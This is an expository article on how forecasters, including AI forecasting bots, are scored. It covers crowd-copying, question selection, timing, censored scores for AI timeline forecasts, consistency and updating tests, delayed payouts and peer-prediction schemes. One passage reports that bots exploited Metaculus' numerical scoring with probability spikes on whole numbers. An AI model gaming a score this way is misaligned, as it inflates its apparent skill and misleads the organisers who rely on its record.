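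Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, it would have ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. Someone who always copied it would therefore look like one of the site's best forecasters without knowing anything about the questions.

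Relative scores don't stop forecasters from copying the community median, because the median usually beats most of the individuals who contribute to it. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for an initial period on many tournament questions, and notes that a bot that waits at 50% during this period will score poorly. FutureEval keeps the professionals' forecasts secret from the bots throughout, but lets the professionals see and discuss each other's forecasts. This suits a comparison of teams, but it makes the professionals' individual ranks harder to interpret, since a weaker professional can learn from a stronger one before the question closes.

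ForecastBench, by contrast, shows every entrant the crowd's forecast. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and for these, entrants receive the platform's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. To measure what entrants add to the crowd's forecast, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the platform's forecast on the due date from the entrant's own, so copying the platform's due-date forecast scores zero.

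In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how copying the crowd's forecasts would score on ForecastBench's published scale, where higher is better and always answering 50% gives a score of 50. An entrant who submitted the crowd's ten-day-old probabilities unchanged would have scored about 71 in August 2026. FRI's own test models scored about 68 when they saw those probabilities and about 52 when they didn't. Most of the models' apparent skill therefore came from the crowd, and they would have scored higher by copying its probabilities exactly.

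Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the platforms' due-date forecasts. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The closest were the superforecasters' median, at 75.6, and an entry from the company Cassi AI, at 76.6. The comparison is slightly harsh on entrants because the due-date forecasts reflect ten more days of news than the supplied ones, though entrants could look up that news.

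### Choosing easy questions

If forecasters can choose which questions to answer, the easiest way to get a good average Brier score is to answer only those with obvious answers. Someone who forecasts only events they correctly consider 99% likely will average about 0.01, while someone who forecasts only events they correctly consider 70% likely will average 0.21.

Platforms that add up points can also encourage forecasters to answer as many questions as possible with little thought. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how Metaculus' former points system let forecasters gain points on many questions even if they were as wrong as possible. The scoring rule was proper, so people who had decided to forecast had an incentive to report their true probabilities, but it also gave them points just for taking part.

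Peer scores solve both problems, because everyone gets about zero on a question that everyone finds easy. Sylvain compares them with Baseline scores, which measure a forecaster against chance. If a tournament adds five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise, a forecaster with 1,200 Baseline points gains another 500, which doubles the squared score that determines the prize. A Peer total of 600 stays at 600. Skipping a question still earns zero, however, so forecasters who care only about points should answer only when they expect to beat the others. Weak forecasters with that aim will look for questions that have attracted even weaker ones.

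ForecastBench has to compare forecasters who answered different questions, because its superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and new AI systems answer new questions. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For questions from prediction platforms, the difficulty is the crowd's Brier score. If one forecaster averages 0.03 on questions where the crowd averaged 0.02, and another averages 0.17 where the crowd averaged 0.20, the first has the better raw score, but the second has the better adjusted score, −0.03 against +0.01. The other half of ForecastBench's questions come from databases and have no crowd forecast, so FRI fits a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together.

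The adjustment isn't perfect, because Dominus found that when the crowd's Brier score on a question is higher by 0.10, the average entrant's is higher by only about 0.07. Entrants therefore look better on questions the crowd finds hard, and an entrant who could choose questions would pick those. ForecastBench limits this kind of selection by ranking only systems that answer at least 95% of the questions and counting any missing answer as 50%. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters' mix of questions had helped them and found that it made almost no difference.

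FRI publishes each average Brier score as a "Brier Index", calculated by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. For a single question, this equals 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, so forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. After a reader pointed this out, FRI acknowledged that the index isn't a proper score, but explained that the ranking is unaffected because it converts the scores only after averaging them. The index is less suitable for comparisons over time. On questions from prediction platforms, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they hadn't made a new forecast in two years, because newly resolved questions had made the overall pool harder.

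### Updating late

A forecaster who waits until just before a question closes has more information than one who answers on the first day. Metaculus tournaments normally deal with this by averaging scores over the question's lifetime. Each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands, and the time before a forecaster's first entry scores zero. Good forecasters therefore gain by starting early and updating often.

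Averaging scores over time can create a new way to cheat on "Will this happen by a certain date?" questions, which are common in AI. These can resolve Yes early but can't resolve No until the end. Suppose a question is open for two months, and a forecaster believes the event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first month and, if it doesn't, a 25% chance of happening at the end of the second. The total chance of a Yes is 40%, so that is the honest forecast for the first month. But if the platform averages only over the time the question was open, the first month's forecast makes up the whole score after an early Yes and only half of it otherwise. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by forecasting 50% in the first month.

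Metaculus prevents this by always averaging over the question's planned lifetime and counting the time after an early resolution as zero. In the example, the first month's forecast then makes up half the score in every case, so 40% is again the best report. Without this rule, forecasters would have a reason to start every such forecast too high, though they sometimes complain that they get few points for being right early.

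Alternatively, the organiser can score everyone's forecasts at a single moment. FutureEval opens each question to bots for an hour and a half and scores the forecasts in place when the question closes. This removes the advantage of constant updating, but it also removes any reward for being right early.

The timing of scoring affects how to interpret results from the Metaculus Cup, a four-month tournament in which humans and bots answer about fifty questions on current events. In the summer 2026 Cup, bots finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that it was the first Cup won by an AI. Jeffrey Liang, who made the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours on it. The Cup uses time-averaged scores, so part of a bot's advantage may come from reading the news around the clock, which most humans don't have time to do.

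FutureEval, which scores everyone at closing time, produced a closer result than the Cup. Its team of professionals beat the team of top bots by 1.25 points per question in spring 2026, which means the professionals gave the actual outcomes about 1.3% more probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points in summer. Neither lead was statistically significant. FutureEval's professionals are also stronger opponents than most Cup entrants, so timing explains at most part of the difference between the two contests.

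Bots weren't eligible for the Cup's $5,000 in prizes, so their makers could compete only for rank. Humans could earn money for a good total without finishing first, but a startup that wants a headline may care most about first place, which would give it the same reason to exaggerate as the forecaster in the opening example. Nothing suggests that the winning bots did this, but with only fifty questions, a lucky gamble would be hard to tell from skill. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, describes bots' tournament successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

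Bots have also exploited the scoring of numerical questions, where forecasters spread probability over a range and get points for how much of it lies close to the answer. If the answer must be a whole number, such as how many problems a model will solve, a forecaster can put narrow spikes on the whole numbers and nothing in between. Spikes that cover a tenth of the range make the probability density ten times as high at every possible answer, which adds 2.3 to the log score whichever answer is right. Bots can submit such a forecast through Metaculus' programming interface, while humans would have to draw it by hand. When Metaculus discovers this, it converts the question to a format that gives each whole number its own probability, so the spikes no longer help.

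## Scoring timeline forecasts before the event happens

Contests need questions that have resolved, and most of the milestones in the best-known AI timeline forecasts haven't been reached. An organiser can still score these forecasts, because every month without the milestone counts against anyone who expected it by now. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that these patients survived past the end of the study, and they call such observations censored.

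### The censored log score

The organiser picks a cut-off date, such as today. If the milestone arrived by the cut-off, each forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the date of arrival. If it hasn't arrived, the score is the logarithm of the total probability they gave to dates after the cut-off. In effect, forecasters answer a multiple-choice question whose options are each date up to the cut-off and "later".

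Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that this score is proper for any cut-off date. Their proof splits the expected penalty for a false forecast into two parts, which are never negative and are both zero when the forecast is honest. One part grows with the error in the reported chance of arrival by the cut-off, and the other grows with the error in how the forecaster spread that chance over individual dates.

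The proof assumes that the cut-off is independent of when the milestone would have arrived. Suppose the question is when AI will score 90% on a benchmark, and the benchmark's owner retires it as soon as a model reaches 85%. If the organiser treats the retirement as a cut-off, forecasters who expected a late date will score well, even though the milestone was probably close.

The organiser also has to score milestones that haven't arrived. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) shows that the censored log score can stop being proper if some cases never get either an arrival date or a cut-off, because those cases drop out of the average. A platform would create the same problem if it ranked forecasters at the end of 2026 only on milestones that had arrived by then. A forecaster who believed a milestone had a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 would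 do best to report 100%, because probability placed on later dates could never improve their score.

Several popular scores in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, are not proper:

- Survival-CRPS adds up squared errors in the forecast chance of arrival by each date. With a fixed cut-off, forecasters do best by piling all their remaining probability onto the cut-off date itself. In a simulation by Rindt and colleagues, the true distribution scored 3.88 and a false one scored 1.65, where lower is better.
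- Concordance measures whether forecasts put events in the right order. A forecaster whose dates were all twenty years too late could get a perfect score.
- The usual Brier score for censored data gives extra weight to some cases to make up for those that researchers lost track of. It fails if the weights are wrong. Zobolas and colleagues show that it can also fail with correct weights if some cases outlast the study, and that it then favours forecasts of early arrival.

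An organiser with a single fixed cut-off doesn't need such weights and can use the ordinary Brier score on whether the milestone arrived by that date.

### What one milestone reveals

Suppose that at the start of 2025, one forecaster gives a 50% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2026, and another gives 10%. Both spread that chance evenly over the 24 months, so the first gives each month 2.1% and the second gives each month 0.42%. The table shows their censored log scores at the end of 2026, using probabilities per month.

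| Outcome | 50% forecaster | 10% forecaster | Who gave the outcome more probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived during 2025–26 | −3.87 | −5.48 | The 50% forecaster, by 5 to 1 |
| Not yet arrived | −0.69 | −0.11 | The 10% forecaster, by 1.8 to 1 |

(Both scores are lower in the first row because the forecasters had to pick out the month, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

The two forecasters disagree sharply, but the outcome is weak evidence of who was right. Someone who initially thought each equally likely to have the right probabilities would be 64% confident in the 10% forecaster if the milestone hasn't arrived, and 83% confident in the 50% forecaster if it has. If five independent milestones were all late, the odds would favor the 10% forecaster by 19 to 1, but the evidence would be weaker if the milestones were linked.

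How a forecaster spreads probability over months can matter more than the total. If the 10% forecaster had put all of it on the month the milestone arrived, they would have beaten the 50% forecaster by almost 5 to 1.

### Probability beyond today

The censored log score doesn't depend on how forecasters spread their probability after the cut-off. Suppose two people each gave a 10% chance that a milestone would arrive by the end of 2026. One put the remaining 90% on 2027 and 2028, and the other put it all after 2060. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, both score −0.11, even though their median dates are more than thirty years apart. So far, neither has lost any points for choosing a striking date.

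Forecasters are eventually penalised for a wrong long-range forecast only if the organiser keeps scoring it. Suppose a forecaster says every January that the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving this year, a 50% chance within three years and a 95% chance within ten. If the organiser scores only the latest forecast each year, the forecaster's penalties total 1.05 points after ten years without the milestone. The first forecast, scored on its own after ten years, receives a penalty of 3.00 points. Forecasters should be free to update, but the organiser should score the old forecasts alongside the new ones.

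### Chains of shorter questions

Organisers can get data sooner by asking about intermediate milestones, and Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on these. The forecasting group AI Futures already builds its timelines this way. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures bases the date partly on the evaluator METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, roughly the length of coding task that AI can complete.

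New measurements show whether AI Futures was right about the growth of time horizons, but not how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, which is just as important for predicting when one will arrive.

The same gap appears in any chain of conditional forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both give 60% to AI completing month-long coding tasks by the end of 2027. The first gives an 80% chance of an automated coder by 2030 if that happens and 30% if it doesn't, or 60% overall. The second gives 30% and 5%, or 20% overall. They get identical scores on the 2027 question whatever happens, although their 2030 forecasts are 40 points apart. Collecting the conditional forecasts in advance still helps, because the log scores for the links add up to the log score for the whole path, so the organiser can score each link as it resolves without changing the total.

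For success on short questions to vouch for a long-run date, the date has to follow from the short-run forecasts, and whatever made those forecasts accurate has to keep working. Someone who extends trend lines will do well on next quarter's benchmark scores for as long as the trend holds, and may know nothing about when it will break. The forecaster also needs to be as honest about the distant link as about the near ones. A person who wants to promote a particular date can earn a good record by copying the crowd on short questions, then use that record to make the date believable. (The delay theorem gives a similar warning about passing any fixed number of tests.)

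Forecasters who do well on other subjects may not do well on AI, even over short periods. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. The newsletter adds that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts think these misses are correlated and amount to one large error that needn't continue. It also reports that AI forecasters tested by FRI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so a good record on ordinary questions may not predict skill on the conditional questions in a chain of forecasts.

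### Checking forecasts against each other

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, at least one number is wrong. Changing both to 55% would improve the total Brier score whatever happens: from 0.41 to 0.405 if the milestone arrives by 2030, from 0.61 to 0.505 if it arrives between 2030 and 2035, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it arrives later. Any inconsistent set of forecasts can be replaced by a consistent one that scores better whatever happens, but the guaranteed improvement can be tiny, as it is here (0.005).

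In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight language models. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A set of forecasts failed a check if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the checks on such pairs.

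The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for the check that the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both. Failures on this check correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The check on an event and its opposite was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being better at both tasks. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so people can compare forecasters before then.

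Forecasts by humans have similar problems. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same AI milestone can shift survey estimates by 10 to 15 years. Commenters on the post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* argued that Metaculus' forecasts contradicted each other, because the forecast gap between two related AI milestones was shorter than the difference between their forecast dates. This mismatch is weaker evidence of a mistake, because different people may have answered each question, and even one consistent person's median gap needn't equal the difference between their median dates.

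A forecaster who knows nothing can pass these checks. Answering 50% to everything passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten. It fails the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. To pass all ten, the forecaster can invent a complete set of probabilities and take every answer from it, which keeps the answers consistent however wrong they are. For instance, they could give every milestone a 5% chance of arriving each year, independently of the others.

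Making forecasts consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts improved on the consistency checks the adjustment targeted, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) moved a GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities to the nearest consistent set, which removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Another method, which used a language model without special training, also removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which trained a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them, left some contradictions but improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

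### Checking how forecasts change

A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they expect to say 60% next month, they have a reason to say 60% now.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test by measuring how well a forecaster's starting probability predicts the change that follows. For a rational forecaster, the slope of this relationship is zero on average. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to go higher and low ones lower, as if the forecaster were becoming more convinced of their first opinion. The paper reports this pattern across a wide range of language models as they reasoned about questions, and models with steeper slopes tended to have worse Brier scores.

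Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use a different test. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When a forecast changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

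(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

This averages zero if the expected value of p′ is p.

Suppose a forecaster's probability that a milestone arrives by 2030 goes from 50% to 80% and back twice. The movement, or sum of squared changes, is 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, but the forecaster ends up as uncertain as at the start. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that the forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Reaching that level would take 23 swings of 30 points, or nearly six years at one revision per quarter.

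Pooling many questions makes the test much stronger. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors also add movement, but they could explain the whole excess only if the reports of someone who believed 50% were spread over a range about 50 points wide. Noise could be a bigger problem for AI systems whose answers vary from run to run. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to AI agents and examines how noise can distort the results.

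A forecaster who never updates passes both tests, because there are no changes to predict and both movement and uncertainty reduction are zero. Someone who says 50% until the question resolves still passes the movement test afterwards, since the final jump to 0% or 100% adds 0.25 of movement and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test can't detect people who ignore evidence, and point out that a rational person may not have seen the evidence.

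Many AI timeline forecasters publish only a central date, which isn't enough to test whether their revisions are rational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values, however erratic, is evidence of irrationality on its own. How far an expected date can reasonably move depends on how uncertain the forecaster was, and the date alone doesn't show that. The same is true of medians. A tester therefore needs the forecaster's probability that the event happens by a fixed date, or the whole distribution.

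This makes it hard to judge the recent swings in AI timelines. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks named forecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence. Only one of them moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of results from new models. When many forecasters revise in the same direction at once, they may be following each other or responding sensibly to the same news.

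Even a steady drift can be rational. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving each year from 2027 on, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is 18.5%, which falls to 14.3% after a year without the milestone. The median stays about 13.5 years away, so the median date becomes a year later. The forecaster could have predicted both changes, provided the milestone didn't arrive. The likely fall in probability is balanced by the small chance that the milestone arrives and the probability rises to 100%. A tester who looks only at milestones that haven't arrived yet will therefore find a drift towards later dates even among rational forecasters.

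### Paying people years later

Astral Codex Ten points out that gamblers on prediction markets don't want to wait fifty years for their payoff. Even a ten-year wait weakens the incentive considerably. Someone who discounts future money at 10% a year values $1,000 paid in ten years at $386 today. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the organiser will close down or lose the records, the value falls to $231.

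If the organiser pays everyone on a fixed date, forecasters still earn the most on average by reporting honestly, because the delay reduces the present value of every possible payment by the same proportion. But the delay also reduces the already small cost of a slight misreport. At $1,000 per point of Brier score, a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 75% loses $2.50 on average, which is worth 58 cents today under these assumptions.

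Paying forecasters as soon as a question resolves biases their forecasts towards Yes, in much the same way as averaging scores over only the time the question was open. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and expects it to take about two years if it does arrive. The organiser pays $1,000 times (1 − Brier score) when the question resolves. At an annual discount rate of 10%, a dollar paid after a Yes is worth 83 cents today and a dollar paid after a No is worth 39 cents, so the forecaster expects to earn the most in today's money by reporting 48%.

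The organiser can remove this bias by having an independent third party hold the money in escrow and release it only on the final date. Escrow also protects forecasters if the organiser closes down, and interest on the account partly compensates them for the wait.

Staged payment removes the bias without making everyone wait so long. Forecasters start by stating the chance that the milestone will arrive in each year if it hasn't arrived before. The organiser pays them for each year's forecast at the end of that year, until the milestone arrives. Payments for Yes and No come at the same time, so discounting favours neither. But forecasters still have much less reason to take care over year ten than over year one, and none to take care over dates after the contract ends.

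Over ten years, many forecasters will change jobs or lose interest. If leaving cancels a person's remaining forecasts, those who are doing badly have the most reason to leave, and the people who stay will look more skilled than the original group was. The organiser can prevent this by continuing to score the last forecast of anyone who leaves. Holding part of each fee in escrow gives people who expect to leave some reason to care about forecasts that resolve after they have gone.

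Money may also be worth more or less to a forecaster once the milestone has arrived. Suppose someone gives artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by the payment date, and expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them if it does. If their payment is based on the Brier score, their best strategy is to report 33%. Neither escrow nor staged payment solves this. An organiser could avoid it by paying before anyone knows the outcome, but would then have to score the forecasts against something already available, such as other people's answers.

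## Scoring forecasts against other people's answers

Other people's answers can be used to score a forecast long before a distant milestone arrives, and some questions will never have a usable outcome. If a government restricts AI development, nobody will see what would have happened without the restriction. If experts disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), events may not settle whether it has arrived. After a catastrophe, forecasters may be unable to collect or spend their payment. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and pays for accuracy when the quarter ends. Respondents get paid only if the firm survives, so they do best to report zero.

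In such cases the organiser can compare each forecaster's answer with other people's. This weakens the case for honesty, because honesty can then at most be an equilibrium, meaning that it gives the best expected score if everyone else is honest too. With a proper scoring rule and a known outcome, honesty gives the best expected score whatever other people report. Lehmann therefore recommends scoring against the truth wherever possible, even if the organiser can check only a few questions, as long as every question has some chance of being checked.

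An example can show how the main methods differ. Suppose an organiser asks a large panel of experts, who all start with a probability of 50%, whether a milestone will arrive by 2060. If the milestone is coming, 40% of the experts have seen an early sign, such as a promising unpublished result. If it isn't, 10% have seen a similar but misleading sign. By Bayes' rule, experts who have seen a sign now put the probability at 80%, and those who haven't put it at 40%.

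### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict each other:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that don't communicate.
2. Every forecaster submits a forecast.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
4. Forecasters earn more the closer they are to the other team's median.

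Honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters expect the other team's median to match their own best estimate of the truth. In Karger and colleagues' model, each forecaster has only one unbiased piece of information to go on, so their best estimate of the truth is also their best estimate of what others will say.

In the example, these two estimates differ. Whether or not the milestone is coming, most experts haven't seen a sign, so the median of honest forecasts is 40%. An expert who has seen a sign believes the probability is 80% but earns the most by reporting 40%. The organiser then gets 40% from everyone and doesn't learn that some experts have seen signs.

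Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they know as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This should work for an obscure article, but not for an unpublished result that a company's employees aren't allowed to discuss.

There are also equilibria in which nobody does any work. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and paying them only if all three give the same number. They might all build careful models and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, anyone who changes their answer alone loses the payment.

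Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know this, and that everyone who does the work reaches the same number. But their argument relies on a prize that is paid only if everyone agrees. If the target is instead the median of a team of twelve, one diligent member can hardly move it, so Anna loses money by giving her careful answer when everyone else says zero.

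Forecasters can also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous and using more than two. For a related method, *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates how many people must collude before they can gain by lying together and honesty stops being an equilibrium.

### Evidence on reciprocal scoring

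Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, they had 1,284 participants from an online recruitment service, randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for $100 bonuses based on how accurately they predicted the outcomes. The second competed for the same bonuses based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third knew that the bonuses would go to randomly chosen people.

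On the main measure, a standardised squared error where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 with outcome-based scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no incentive. The two scoring methods did not differ significantly, and both produced significantly better results than no incentive. People under reciprocal scoring also spent about as long on the survey as those scored against outcomes.

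On a second measure, which used five points of each forecaster's probability distribution, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than outcome-based scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). This measure adds up the squared distance from each point to the outcome. It isn't proper, because a forecaster would do best by putting all five points on the same number. The gap may only mean that the reciprocal group gave wider ranges.

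The experiment was a favourable test of the method. Lehmann points out that participants predicted the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters rather than a group like themselves. They could reasonably expect the panel to be close to the truth, and the superforecasters were competing on accuracy against the outcomes. On a question about AI in 2060, nobody in either group would have that incentive to be accurate. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding than the participants in this study.

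In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, but their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their combined median for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%.

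*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued for using the method on threats to humanity's survival, where feedback comes slowly or not at all. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it that year. Participants gave their own forecasts of catastrophes and separately predicted what the tournament's superforecasters and subject experts would say. Asking for both separates people's beliefs from their guesses about others. But the organiser can score only the guesses before the outcomes are known, and someone who understands the group can guess well without understanding the risk.

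If the whole group makes the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for repeating it. Someone who rightly expected AI to solve a Millennium Problem in 2026 would have had to report a probability near the top forecasters' 5% to score well.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is designed to reward people for revealing what most others don't know. Each respondent picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of the other respondents will pick each answer. An answer's information score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, so answers that are more common than predicted earn points. Respondents also receive a log score for their predictions, which gives them a reason to predict honestly.

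In the example, experts who have seen a sign answer Yes and expect 34% of the panel to answer Yes. The rest answer No and expect 22% to answer Yes.

| | Milestone is coming | Milestone isn't coming |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering Yes | 40% | 10% |
| Average predicted share | 26% | 23% |
| Information score for Yes | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| Information score for No | −0.20 | +0.16 |

An expert who has seen a sign thinks the first column is 80% likely, so they expect 0.17 points for saying Yes and −0.12 for saying No. An expert who hasn't seen one expects −0.33 for Yes and 0.02 for No, so both do best by answering honestly. The organiser also learns more than a majority vote would reveal, because most of the panel says No whether or not the milestone is coming, but Yes is more common than predicted only if it is.

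This result requires all respondents to start from the same beliefs and to draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Prelec's proof also assumes an infinite number of respondents, which *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) calls its biggest limitation. Later versions of the method work with only a few. Lehmann notes that in published survey data, respondents often start from very different beliefs, and AI experts do too.

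If everyone says No and predicts that everyone else will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted, so its information score is zero. Honest panels do better on this part of the payment, and according to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), Prelec showed that no other equilibrium gives respondents a higher expected information score than honesty does. But an honest panel loses points on its predictions, while a panel that always says No predicts itself perfectly. If the two parts have equal weight, the payments to the whole panel add up to zero in both cases, so always saying No pays as well on average as honesty and requires no research.

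In a stranger equilibrium, everyone says Yes when they mean No, and No when they mean Yes. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of methods that don't rely on knowing respondents' initial beliefs, at least one such relabelling always scores as well as honesty or better. People are unlikely to swap the labels by accident, but they can easily settle on a conventional answer without discussing it.

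Experiments provide little evidence about whether the formula itself makes people honest, because researchers usually don't explain it to respondents. They just tell them that honest answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This often works. In one study, people who were asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%. Others who were told that honest answers would earn the most said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donations were real.

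When players do understand how the payments work, they may exploit them. Lehmann describes an experiment with a simpler game of this type, in which players saw the possible payments and played many rounds. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while a comparison group with fixed pay answered more truthfully. However, the game made coordination unusually easy, and honest answers took no effort, which made it easier for the group with fixed pay to be truthful.

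### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a late participant's forecast in place of the outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is paid for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, judged by the final forecast.

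If the final forecast is r, a forecaster who moved the market from p to q receives

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the expected gain in log score if r is the true probability. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and so has more information than any of them had.

The gap between a forecaster and the final forecast is essential to making honesty the better strategy. Suppose the market starts at 50%, and the first expert hasn't seen a sign and so believes 40%. If the next forecast were the final one, honesty would earn this expert 0.02 on average, but reporting 80%, as if they had seen a sign, would earn 0.16 because the next expert would believe them. If the final forecast comes much later, other people's evidence will have revealed the answer by then, so honesty still earns 0.02 on average but the lie loses 0.36.

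In this example, Srinivasan and colleagues' theorem guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium if the final forecast comes at least 68 places later, though a smaller gap may be enough. With a 68-place gap, the organiser would need about 168 forecasters on average to score about 100 of them. Closing the market at random also matters because the last trader has great power over everyone's payments but, as *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains, can't exploit it without knowing that they are last.

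The theorem assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs, update them rationally, and each have some evidence of their own. It also assumes that their evidence is independent given the outcome. AI experts who read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks violate this independence condition, so later experts may add little to what the first few knew.

If everyone repeats the opening 50%, nobody improves on anyone else, so all scored forecasters get zero. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible than honesty because it earns forecasters less. But it is still an equilibrium, and an expert who honestly reported 80% would lose 0.22. Their model also leaves out the effort of doing research, and that effort makes repeating the last number more tempting.

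There is little evidence so far, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments. Lehmann mentions a market on whether psychology studies would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. None of the participating psychologists objected, but they had traded believing that real results would decide their payments. Their behaviour is therefore no evidence of how people would trade if they knew that real results would not be used. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money variant in which a random draw picks the winning side, with odds set by the final price, and participants share their evidence by chat.

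Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of scoring people's answers against other people's and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet.

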